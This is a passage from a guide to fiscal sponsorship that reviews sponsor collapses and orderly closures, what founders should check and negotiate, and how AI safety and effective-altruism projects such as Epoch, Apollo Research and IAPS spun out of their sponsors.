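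Fewer than 100 projects lost roughly $1 million in total. The largest known loss was at the Afghan Women's Mission, which had about $405,000 for schools and health care held at the Center. Peaceful Uprising, a climate group, went from four paid staff to all volunteers. Many projects couldn't tell how much they had lost because they had no reliable record of what donors had given.

The director denied diverting any money. He wrote that the Center had spent everything on the projects, on supporting them, and on maintaining the Center and its tax exemption. But beyond its 10% fee, the Center had no right to use project money for its own upkeep. Project leaders also circulated an unconfirmed story that the Center had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to an email scam. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported that the FBI and the state attorney general were looking into the case by May 2012, and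 said the projects were unlikely to recover much.

### The San Francisco Parks Alliance

The San Francisco Parks Alliance, which closed in June 2025, sponsored more than 80 neighbourhood groups that looked after parks, gardens and public staircases. Amanda Montez, who became its programmes director in 2017, told KQED (2025) that within a month she had found unrecorded loans to projects and more than $400,000 in receipts that nobody had submitted to the city for reimbursement. She also found signs that the Alliance had mixed projects' money with its general funds and used it as collateral for loans. She said her managers did not take her concerns seriously. She and her team set up better records, but she left in 2019.

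The Alliance's net assets then fell from almost $30 million in 2019 to about −$500,000 by June 2024, according to a city supervisor quoted by The Potrero View. Its tax returns showed a loss in each of the last five years. At a hearing after the collapse, city supervisors learned that the chief operating officer had never logged into the Alliance's financial software.

San Francisco's parks department learned of the cash shortage in June 2024, when a donor forwarded a message in which the Alliance's chief executive called the organisation "cash poor". 48 Hills reports from public records that the head of the department wrote to the Alliance that month but did not warn other city agencies until April 2025. Mission Local (2025) reports that the Port of San Francisco invited construction bids in July 2024 for a waterfront park, for which it was expecting millions of dollars from the Alliance.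 The neighbourhood groups learned of the deficit only when the Alliance was about to close.

The Alliance admitted spending at least $3.8 million in restricted funds on its own operations. Much of that money was for large city projects, but the neighbourhood groups say they lost about $1.7 million. The director of Sutro Stewards, which restores habitat and maintains trails, told Pena (2025) that it had close to $200,000 with the Alliance (*SF nonprofit subpoenaed after community groups report millions in donation money missing*). A few groups' employees were on the Alliance's payroll and lost their jobs in June, according to KQED's *Ex-Leaders of Parks Alliance to Testify on Misuse of Millions*.

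Shortly before it closed, the Alliance had about $1.6 million in assets and $4.6 million in obligations. If all claims ranked equally, creditors would recover at most 35 cents on the dollar, or about $70,000 for Sutro Stewards. A lawyer who works on such cases told The Potrero View that the city was not entitled to repayment ahead of the neighbourhood groups, except for unpaid taxes. The Alliance used an "assignment for the benefit of creditors", an alternative to bankruptcy court in which an outside firm collects what is left and pays the creditors. At least one group had to submit its claim by 1 December 2025, and the lawyer warned that groups filing late could lose their right to claim.

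Some people got their money out in time. A local merchant who had given $27,500 for a new staircase read about the Alliance's problems, asked for his donation back and got it. Early withdrawals like this leave less for everyone else. In the example of the ten projects, if two teams with $300,000 each withdrew everything before the sponsor stopped paying, the other eight would recover 58 cents on the dollar instead of 67, even without any other creditors.

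### Orderly closures and new service providers

A sponsor can also close without losing anyone's money. Open Collective Foundation, which sponsored several hundred US groups through an online platform, announced in early 2024 that it would dissolve at the end of the year. Projects had until the autumn to spend their balances or transfer them to another charity. They still had to act quickly, because the foundation stopped accepting donations within weeks of the announcement.

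A closure announced in advance can still be disorderly if the money is already gone. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers, in Philadelphia, announced in November 2025 that its sponsorship programme would close on 31 December. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that by then projects had been struggling for months with overdue invoices and payroll problems, and that one leader had held emergency fundraisers because she couldn't get the money she had already raised. According to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*, the Federation had lost more than $400,000. It promised to raise a relief fund, but its chief executive could not say when the money would be available.

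An orderly closure is hard to fund because a sponsor loses its income before it finishes its work. Suppose a sponsor charges 7% on projects that spend $4 million a year, which brings in $280,000. Its fees fall as projects leave, but it still needs accountants to close the books, report to funders and file the last tax returns. If closing takes six months and costs continue at $280,000 a year, the sponsor needs about $140,000 in unrestricted cash. A sponsor without that reserve will be tempted to pay for its closure with project money.

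Charities that act early have more options. In *Mission Critical*, Fruchterman describes how his technology nonprofit, Tech Matters, lost government grants in 2025, was in danger of closing, and found new homes for its programmes.

A sponsor survives a change of service provider, though the change can look like a failure. Arabella Advisors was a company that ran operations for several large sponsors, including New Venture Fund. In November 2025 it sold this business to a new company, Sunflower Services, and announced that it would cease operations. The sponsors, which had supported nearly 200 projects in the previous year, continued and became Sunflower's owners, according to Sunflower Services (2025). The same operations team moved to the new company. Sunflower promised a "seamless" transition, but projects should still watch for late payroll or missing records after such a change. The same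 charities continued to hold the projects' grants. Similarly, if Impact Ops stopped doing SparkWell's bookkeeping, SparkWell's parent charity, Anti Entropy, would still hold the projects' money.

| Sponsor | What happened | Projects | Project money lost | Notice to projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroDivide (2016) | Alleged misuse | Renaissance Journalism and one in-house programme | About $606,000, partly recovered | None |
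| International Humanities Center (2012) | Suspected misuse | More than 200 | About $1 million | About a month, and only for some |
| San Francisco Parks Alliance (2025) | Admitted misuse | More than 80 | About $1.7 million, according to the groups | Almost none |
| Open Collective Foundation (2024) | Orderly closure | Several hundred | Projects could spend or transfer their balances | About ten months |
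| Arabella Advisors (2025) | Change of service provider | Nearly 200 | None; the sponsors kept the money | Immediate change |

### What to check before joining

A founder should first read the sponsor's latest audited accounts and its last few annual tax returns, which are public in the United States. Founders who read the Parks Alliance's returns would have seen one loss after another. At the International Humanities Center, the lack of an annual independent audit should have been a warning. Nonprofit Quarterly found that the Center had not followed this standard practice, though California requires an audit from nonprofits with gross revenue of more than $2 million and the Center had passed that threshold in 2006. Founders might not have spotted ZeroDivide's problems in public documents in time, since its accounts were allegedly inaccurate and it collapsed before a missing return would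 have stood out.

The most useful check is to compare the sponsor's money with what it should hold for its projects. Its cash and short-term investments should at least equal its total project balances, after allowing for grants that have not yet arrived. Its unrestricted net assets should be positive and include enough cash to pay for an orderly closure. Owning a building doesn't help much because the sponsor can't use it to pay staff. This check would have revealed problems at the International Humanities Center almost four years before it sent its first letter to projects.

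Published accounts go out of date quickly. When the Parks Alliance closed in June 2025, its latest available tax return was for 2023. A team with a one-year grant could finish its work and leave before its sponsor published accounts for that year. So founders should ask for a current balance sheet and the total of all project balances on the same date. They should also ask existing projects how long the sponsor takes to pay an invoice, and whether that has changed recently.

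### What to ask for in the agreement

A separate bank account is the strongest protection on this list, though few small projects will get one. A sponsor can more easily keep all its projects' money in one restricted account, apart from its operating money. Either arrangement makes misuse easier to spot and the remaining money easier to trace. At the Parks Alliance, the parks department insisted on separate accounts only after the Alliance had spent the money. The sponsor can still move money out of a restricted account, so projects should ask for read-only access or regular bank statements. Such access might have exposed ZeroDivide, because its false reports would have been hard to reconcile with the bank's records.

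Monthly statements should list every donation, payment and fee, and the closing balance. A statement from the sponsor's accounting software shows what the project should have, not what is in the bank, so it would not have revealed misuse at any of these sponsors. But the International Humanities Center's projects could have used such statements to see how much they had lost and as evidence for a claim. Copies of past statements also help if a new service provider loses records.

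The agreement should require the sponsor to tell projects and their funders promptly about signs of distress, for example within five working days. Useful triggers include:

- the sponsor uses restricted money for anything outside its purpose, even as a loan;
- its cash falls below the total of its project balances;
- it misses a payroll, tax or insurance payment;
- its auditor doubts that it can continue operating;
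- it decides to close or to replace the company that runs its finances.

With such a clause, the Parks Alliance's groups could have learned about the cash shortage in June 2024, a year before the closure. A sponsor hiding a shortfall may ignore the clause, but the clause gives honest managers a clear rule and makes silence a breach of contract.

A project can also name a successor sponsor in the agreement, ideally one that has already agreed in principle to take the project. The clause should require the current sponsor to transfer the remaining money and records by a fixed date if it closes. Naming a successor would have been most useful at Open Collective Foundation, where the money was available but many projects needed a new sponsor at the same time. It would not have saved the money that ZeroDivide had already spent, though the state was able to send the damages to Renaissance Journalism's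 new sponsor.

A sponsor may not change its standard agreement for three researchers, but it will probably listen to a major funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends several grants through Ashgro, so one request from the fund for quarterly balance sheets could help all of those projects. Funders can also limit losses by paying in instalments. If the researchers receive $75,000 a quarter instead of $300,000 at the start, a sponsor that fails in the first quarter can lose no more than $75,000 of their money. Instalments limit the loss only if the funder checks what happened to the last payment before sending the next. The Baker Street Foundation gave the Parks Alliance about $3 million in stages for playgrounds and a dog run, but the Alliance still spent $1.9 million of it on its own operations.

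## When and how do projects leave a sponsor?

A project whose sponsor fails may have only weeks to move elsewhere. A project leaving a solvent sponsor can plan the move, which may still take months or years. After Effective Ventures announced its closure, Giving What We Can took about eight months to leave, and the Centre for Effective Altruism took more than two years.

### Why projects leave

Growth makes a percentage fee harder to justify. Epoch, which studies trends in AI development, left Rethink Priorities in early 2025. According to Epoch AI (2026), it spent $5 million that year, 70% more than the year before, which implies about $2.9 million in 2024, its last full year of sponsorship. At Rethink Priorities' usual starting rate of 14%, the fee would have been about $410,000. Epoch may have negotiated a lower rate, but its budget was nearly four times the illustrative break-even point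 of $750,000. Its grants were also growing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an $8.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, soon after the exit. A 14% fee on that grant alone would have been $1.19 million.

Large projects often want their own board as well. Epoch now has a four-member board that includes its director, Jaime Sevilla. The Centre for Effective Altruism said in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that it wanted an operations team and a governance structure that fitted its needs more closely. Soon after leaving, Giving What We Can reported some benefits of running its own operations, such as clearer internal processes, but it had little experience of the drawbacks at that point.

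Some projects no longer want to share legal risks. One commenter on Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the December 2023 announcement of the closure, thought that the Centre for Effective Altruism created more legal risk than the other projects there, and that EA Funds and Giving What We Can could tolerate less because they pass on large amounts of donors' money. The argument is reasonable, but EA Funds later chose to leave by merging with the Centre.

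Projects can also disagree about whose money to accept. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that grew out of Rethink Priorities' AI policy team, takes no money from for-profit organisations, according to IAPS's *Governance*. Epoch does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and now publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. Both policies are defensible, but someone criticising one project could also fault their shared sponsor for the other's policy.

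A sponsored project can earn commercial income without leaving, because a charity may sell research that serves its purposes. Epoch, for example, carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. But a charity has no shares to sell, so a team that wants venture capital needs to form a company. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, left Rethink Priorities for this reason.

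Sometimes the parent organisation decides that a project should leave. Effective Ventures told all its projects to leave because it was closing. The board of CFG, a European think tank on technology governance, moved its work on advanced AI into a new foundation called Arq. CFG's *Advanced AI programme finds a new home* explains that the field was developing so fast that it needed an institution of its own.

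### Why some projects stay or join late

A project's budget can pass the break-even point and the project can still have good reasons to stay. Its leaders may not want to manage accountants, or a key researcher may be halfway through a visa application. Some teams join a sponsor after preparing for independence. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute did so because its director did not want to hire operations staff.

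Good board members are also scarce. A commenter on the Effective Ventures announcement suggested five for a small organisation and seven to nine for a medium-sized one, because three leave too little room for resignations and conflicts of interest, as Effective Ventures found after FTX failed. At five each, eleven independent projects would need 55 board members. The commenter thought a field of many separate organisations would need several hundred, some with legal, accounting or management experience that few people in effective altruism have.

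Tax classification is a less obvious reason to stay. To remain a public charity, an organisation that relies on donations normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the total. If a team receives $7.5 million over five years, with $6 million from one private foundation and $75,000 from each of 20 other donors, only $150,000 of the foundation's money counts. The team's public support is $1.65 million, or 22%, which is below the required third.

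A charity that gets at least 10% of its support from the public can still qualify as a public charity if other evidence, such as active fundraising, shows that it depends on the public. If it fails the test, it becomes a private foundation, which other foundations find harder to fund. A project inside a large sponsor doesn't have to pass the test itself. Teams funded through donor-advised funds are less likely to fail, since those grants come from public charities and generally count in full as public support. The IRS also gives new charities five years before it applies the test.

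### A spin-out in order

By its fourth year, the team in California, London and Prague might have ten staff, a $1.5 million budget and $600,000 in unspent funds at its Model A sponsor. If it wants to be independent by 1 January, it should start the process of leaving the sponsor during the previous winter.

The team first sets up a new legal entity and recruits a board. An independent board member should negotiate with the sponsor, because the project's director is still the sponsor's employee. The team must also decide how many countries it needs an entity in. Giving What We Can set up charities in the United States and the United Kingdom and planned one in Canada. A cheaper option for a British charity with American donors is a "Friends of" organisation, a US charity that raises money for it.

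If the team files Form 1023 in early March, it can expect the IRS's decision by about September, based on recent waiting times. The wait does much less harm than it would at the start of a project, because the researchers keep working and drawing salaries under the sponsor.

Meanwhile, the new board and the sponsor negotiate an exit agreement. It lists what will move, sets the transfer date and specifies who pays for claims about events before that date. Sponsors often ask the new charity to take on the project's old liabilities. The new board should limit this to liabilities it knows about, or at least to those the project itself caused.

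Each funder should hear about the plan before the parties sign. If a foundation gave money for research on language models, the sponsor can usually grant the unspent part to another charity for the same research without breaking the restriction. But the grant contract may require the funder's consent, and the funder will need a new contract for any unpaid instalments. If one foundation is slow to answer, the sponsor can keep that grant and continue paying for the work while the rest moves.

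The sponsor transfers the restricted money as a grant for the same purposes. It will probably hold some back for late invoices and the final payroll. With $600,000 in the account, it might send $540,000 on the exit date and whatever is left three months later. The team should check whether the sponsor charges a fee on the transfer. A sponsor that charges on income has already taken its fee, but one that charges 7% of spending might count the transfer as spending and keep $42,000.

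A project's contracts do not transfer automatically when it leaves, so the landlord, the cloud provider and any AI company that gives the team special access to its models may each have to agree to a new contracting party. The sponsor also has to sign over the project's code, datasets, trained models, trademarks and domain names that it owns. A former employee of the sponsor may hold the only password to the website or cloud accounts, so the team should check that someone who is staying with the project controls them.

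The staff then change employer. In the United States, the sponsor normally ends their employment and the new charity hires them. The two organisations must agree on who pays for unused holiday and make sure there is no gap in health insurance. Moving staff on 1 January can avoid paying some payroll taxes twice, because certain annual limits start again with a new employer. In Britain, rules known as TUPE usually transfer staff automatically on their existing terms. The researcher in Prague may only need the employer of record to sign a contract with the new charity.

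A project that leaves its sponsor also has to replace its staff benefits. Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025) shows that IAPS staff received health insurance and leave through Rethink Priorities. An independent IAPS would have to buy insurance and write its own policies before the first employee moved.

Staff visas can determine when a project leaves its sponsor. In Britain, the new organisation needs a licence to sponsor foreign workers' visas, and in the US it usually has to file a new petition for each foreign worker. Nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, but companies generally are not, so a researcher who moves from a charity to a company may have to enter a lottery.

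Finally, the old and new systems need to run side by side for a while. In January 2026, about six months before the institute's planned exit, IAPS's *Finance Manager* (2026) advertised its first dedicated finance job. The manager would set up accounts for a US and a UK entity, with help from the finance team at its sponsor, Rethink Priorities. The salary was $105,000 to $115,000, so six months of overlap would cost about $55,000 before benefits. Preparing for the exit also added to the workload of Rethink Priorities' operations staff.

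### Why leaving is quicker under Model C

A Model C project is already a separate entity, so it does not have to rehire staff or move contracts, and it usually does not have to transfer intellectual property. The team applies for its own charitable status if it lacks it, asks funders to pay it directly, and settles what happens to money the sponsor has raised but not yet granted. If the team already has charitable status, leaving might take only weeks.

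In exchange for the quick exit, the founders have to set up the entity and run its payroll themselves from the beginning. Model L falls in between. The sponsor can transfer its ownership of the LLC to the new charity, and the staff, contracts and code stay in the LLC.

### Leaving to become a company

A charity must use its assets for charitable purposes and may not give them to private owners. If donors paid for a suite of tests for language models, the sponsor cannot give the code to the founders' start-up, even if the founders wrote all of it. The sponsor can sell the code at a fair price and spend the proceeds on its charitable work.

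Selling a project's code to its founders' start-up for less than it is worth can bring heavy penalties. Suppose the code is worth $400,000 and the start-up pays $100,000. If the founders count as insiders of the sponsor, for example because their project makes up a substantial part of its activities, they owe a 25% tax on the $300,000 difference, or $75,000. If they do not correct the transaction in time, they owe another 200%, or $600,000. The sponsor may also lose its tax exemption. Its best protection is to have people with no stake in the deal approve it, rely on an outside valuation and record their reasons.

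Apollo Research followed much of this procedure. In January 2026, it announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns (Apollo Research, 2026). An outside firm valued the intellectual property that Apollo wanted to keep, and the new company bought it at that price, which the announcement does not give. The nonprofit's remaining money was to support its mission, for example by funding research on how AI models come to deceive people. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* confirmed in November 2026 that Apollo was now a public benefit corporation. The company sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents.

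Apollo argued that it could not meet the growing demand for its tests as a nonprofit. This is plausible, since investors can finance a product team more quickly than most foundations can. Taking investors' money also means that some of Apollo's owners will expect a return. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the first such director, Daniel Kokotajlo, could be outvoted.

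A valuation of intellectual property also leaves out much of what donors paid for. A research group's greatest asset is often its staff, and a charity does not own their skills or reputations. Donors may feel that their grants built a team for the benefit of investors. Apollo says it had told foundations since 2023 that it might become a company, which gave them a chance to object or set conditions. Other founders who are considering forming a company should tell donors before accepting a grant.

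Luthien, another AI safety group, decided to form a public benefit corporation as its main operating entity because it had joined an accelerator, running from January to April 2026, that accepted only for-profit companies. It was also still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax status. Luthien contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit about the remaining grant money.

A company can still receive some charitable money. Apollo expects philanthropic funding to continue for its governance work and part of its research. A private foundation that makes such a grant must exercise expenditure responsibility, so some earlier donors may not continue.

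### How long did real exits take?

Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that all its projects would leave, and expected this to take one to two years. Giving What We Can left well ahead of that schedule, on 31 August 2024. 80,000 Hours left on 1 April 2025, almost 16 months after the announcement.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which announced its departure in January 2024, took longer. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) explains that it later decided to leave together with EA Funds, aiming for 1 July 2025. Its report on 2025, *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), says that it was still part of Effective Ventures and that the process had taken longer than planned. The original forecast was reasonable for a single project but too optimistic for the whole group, because the sponsor could not finish the process until its slowest project had left.

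IAPS planned to leave Rethink Priorities in summer 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. In April its governance page still described it as a sponsored project. An IAPS job advert from August, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* (2026), did not mention a sponsor, although one from January had, which is consistent with an exit but does not prove one. The August advert offered much the same benefits as the January one, which could mean that Rethink Priorities still provided them or that IAPS had copied them.

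The dates for the Existential Risk Alliance, which runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, are also approximate. Impala's *Rethink Priorities* shows that the alliance was still a project of that organization during 2023. By April 2024, Rethink Priorities was describing it as an independent nonprofit and a successful former project.

| Project and sponsor | Date of exit | Size near exit | Stated reason | New legal form |
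|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, Rethink Priorities | Early 2025 | About $2.9 million spent in 2024 | None given; it gained its own board | US charity |
| Apollo Research, Rethink Priorities | Announced January 2026 | Not stated | Demand for its work and a need for greater scale | Public benefit corporation |
| Existential Risk Alliance, Rethink Priorities | 2023 or early 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Nonprofit |
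| IAPS, Rethink Priorities | Planned for summer 2026; unconfirmed | About $10 million a year; about 50 staff expected by the end of 2026 | Greater impact, partly because of different operational needs | US and UK entities planned |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, Effective Ventures | Between February 2024 and April 2025 | Not stated | Sponsor closing | Nonprofit |
| 80,000 Hours, Effective Ventures | 1 April 2025 | About $10.4 million in costs in 2024 | Sponsor closing; more legal, financial and reputational independence | UK nonprofit company and UK charity |
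| Centre for Effective Altruism, Effective Ventures | Still there in its report on 2025 | Not stated | Sponsor closing; its own operations and governance | Merger with EA Funds planned |

The figure for 80,000 Hours comes from a reader's calculation posted under 80,000 Hours' review of its work. The reader also asked why it needed two entities. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), the company runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service, the charity handles donations and owns the intellectual property, and one person sits on both boards. The split probably keeps donated assets under charity law while giving the company more freedom in its daily work. It also requires a second board and a second set of accounts.

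Temporary fiscal sponsorship can last for years. The Centre for the Governance of AI left the University of Oxford and relaunched as a nonprofit in 2021, and it thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for "temporary fiscal sponsorship". It was still under that sponsorship at the beginning of 2024.

Epoch and Apollo each stayed with Rethink Priorities for roughly two and a half years, even though both were well funded and had help from a large operations team. SparkWell requires projects to leave within 24 months, so a founder who joins it should begin preparing to leave during the first year.

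### Projects that closed or changed sponsor

Organisations announce when they become independent, but few announce when a project ends. Of the 15 projects that Rethink Priorities had supported by the end of 2025, six appear to still be there, and three (Epoch, Apollo and the Existential Risk Alliance) have publicly become independent. Its programme page does not report what happened to the other six or so. Between a third and all of the roughly nine projects that have left may therefore have become independent organisations.

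The unexplained departures probably include several of the first projects. Rethink Priorities named five projects at the programme's launch and now lists only one of them, Epoch, as a former project. Some of the others may have become independent with little publicity or ended as planned, as a retreat would. The closures at Effective Ventures, such as those of Project Solve and Wytham Abbey, are better documented.

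Other projects move to a new sponsor. Truthful AI came to Rethink Priorities from another sponsor. That sponsor may have been Effective Ventures, since one commenter on the closure asked what would happen to the team led by Owain Evans, Truthful AI's director. A team that switches sponsors still needs new contracts, employers and visas, but it does not need to recruit a board or wait for IRS approval. Switching suits a project that wants to remain sponsored but is unhappy with its current sponsor.

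Research organisations can also act as sponsors by hosting related projects for a while. The Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI safety, started at the research nonprofit FAR.AI and had become an independent nonprofit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

### Exit terms to agree on the first day

A Model A project has little power to negotiate once the sponsor holds its money and employs its staff. Founders should therefore ask for these terms before the first grant arrives:

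- The project can leave for any suitable charity after a fixed notice period, such as 90 days, and the sponsor cannot refuse without a good reason. A named committee can enforce this right if the director has left or the sponsor has dismissed them.
- The sponsor will transfer all unspent project money, apart from a stated reserve for final bills. The agreement should set deadlines for the main payment and for the reserve.
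- The sponsor will not charge its usual fee again on money that leaves with the project. Any separate exit fee should have an upper limit.
- Code, data, trained models, domain names and contact lists will move with the project, as far as the law and other people's rights allow. The agreement should attach a list, and the team should update it every year.
- The new organisation will take on only the liabilities that came from the project's own work.
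- The sponsor will let the new organisation hire the project's staff, and will keep employing visa holders for a limited time if their paperwork is late and the project can pay for it.
- If the team wants to become a company, an independent expert will value the assets, and nobody with a stake in the company will vote on the sale. The agreement should say who pays the expert.

The sponsor will also want some certainty about when a project will leave. It may ask for a longer notice period if the project is large, since losing a project with a $3 million annual budget and a 7% fee would cost it $210,000 a year. Founders can ask to speak to someone from the last project that left about how long it waited for its final payment.
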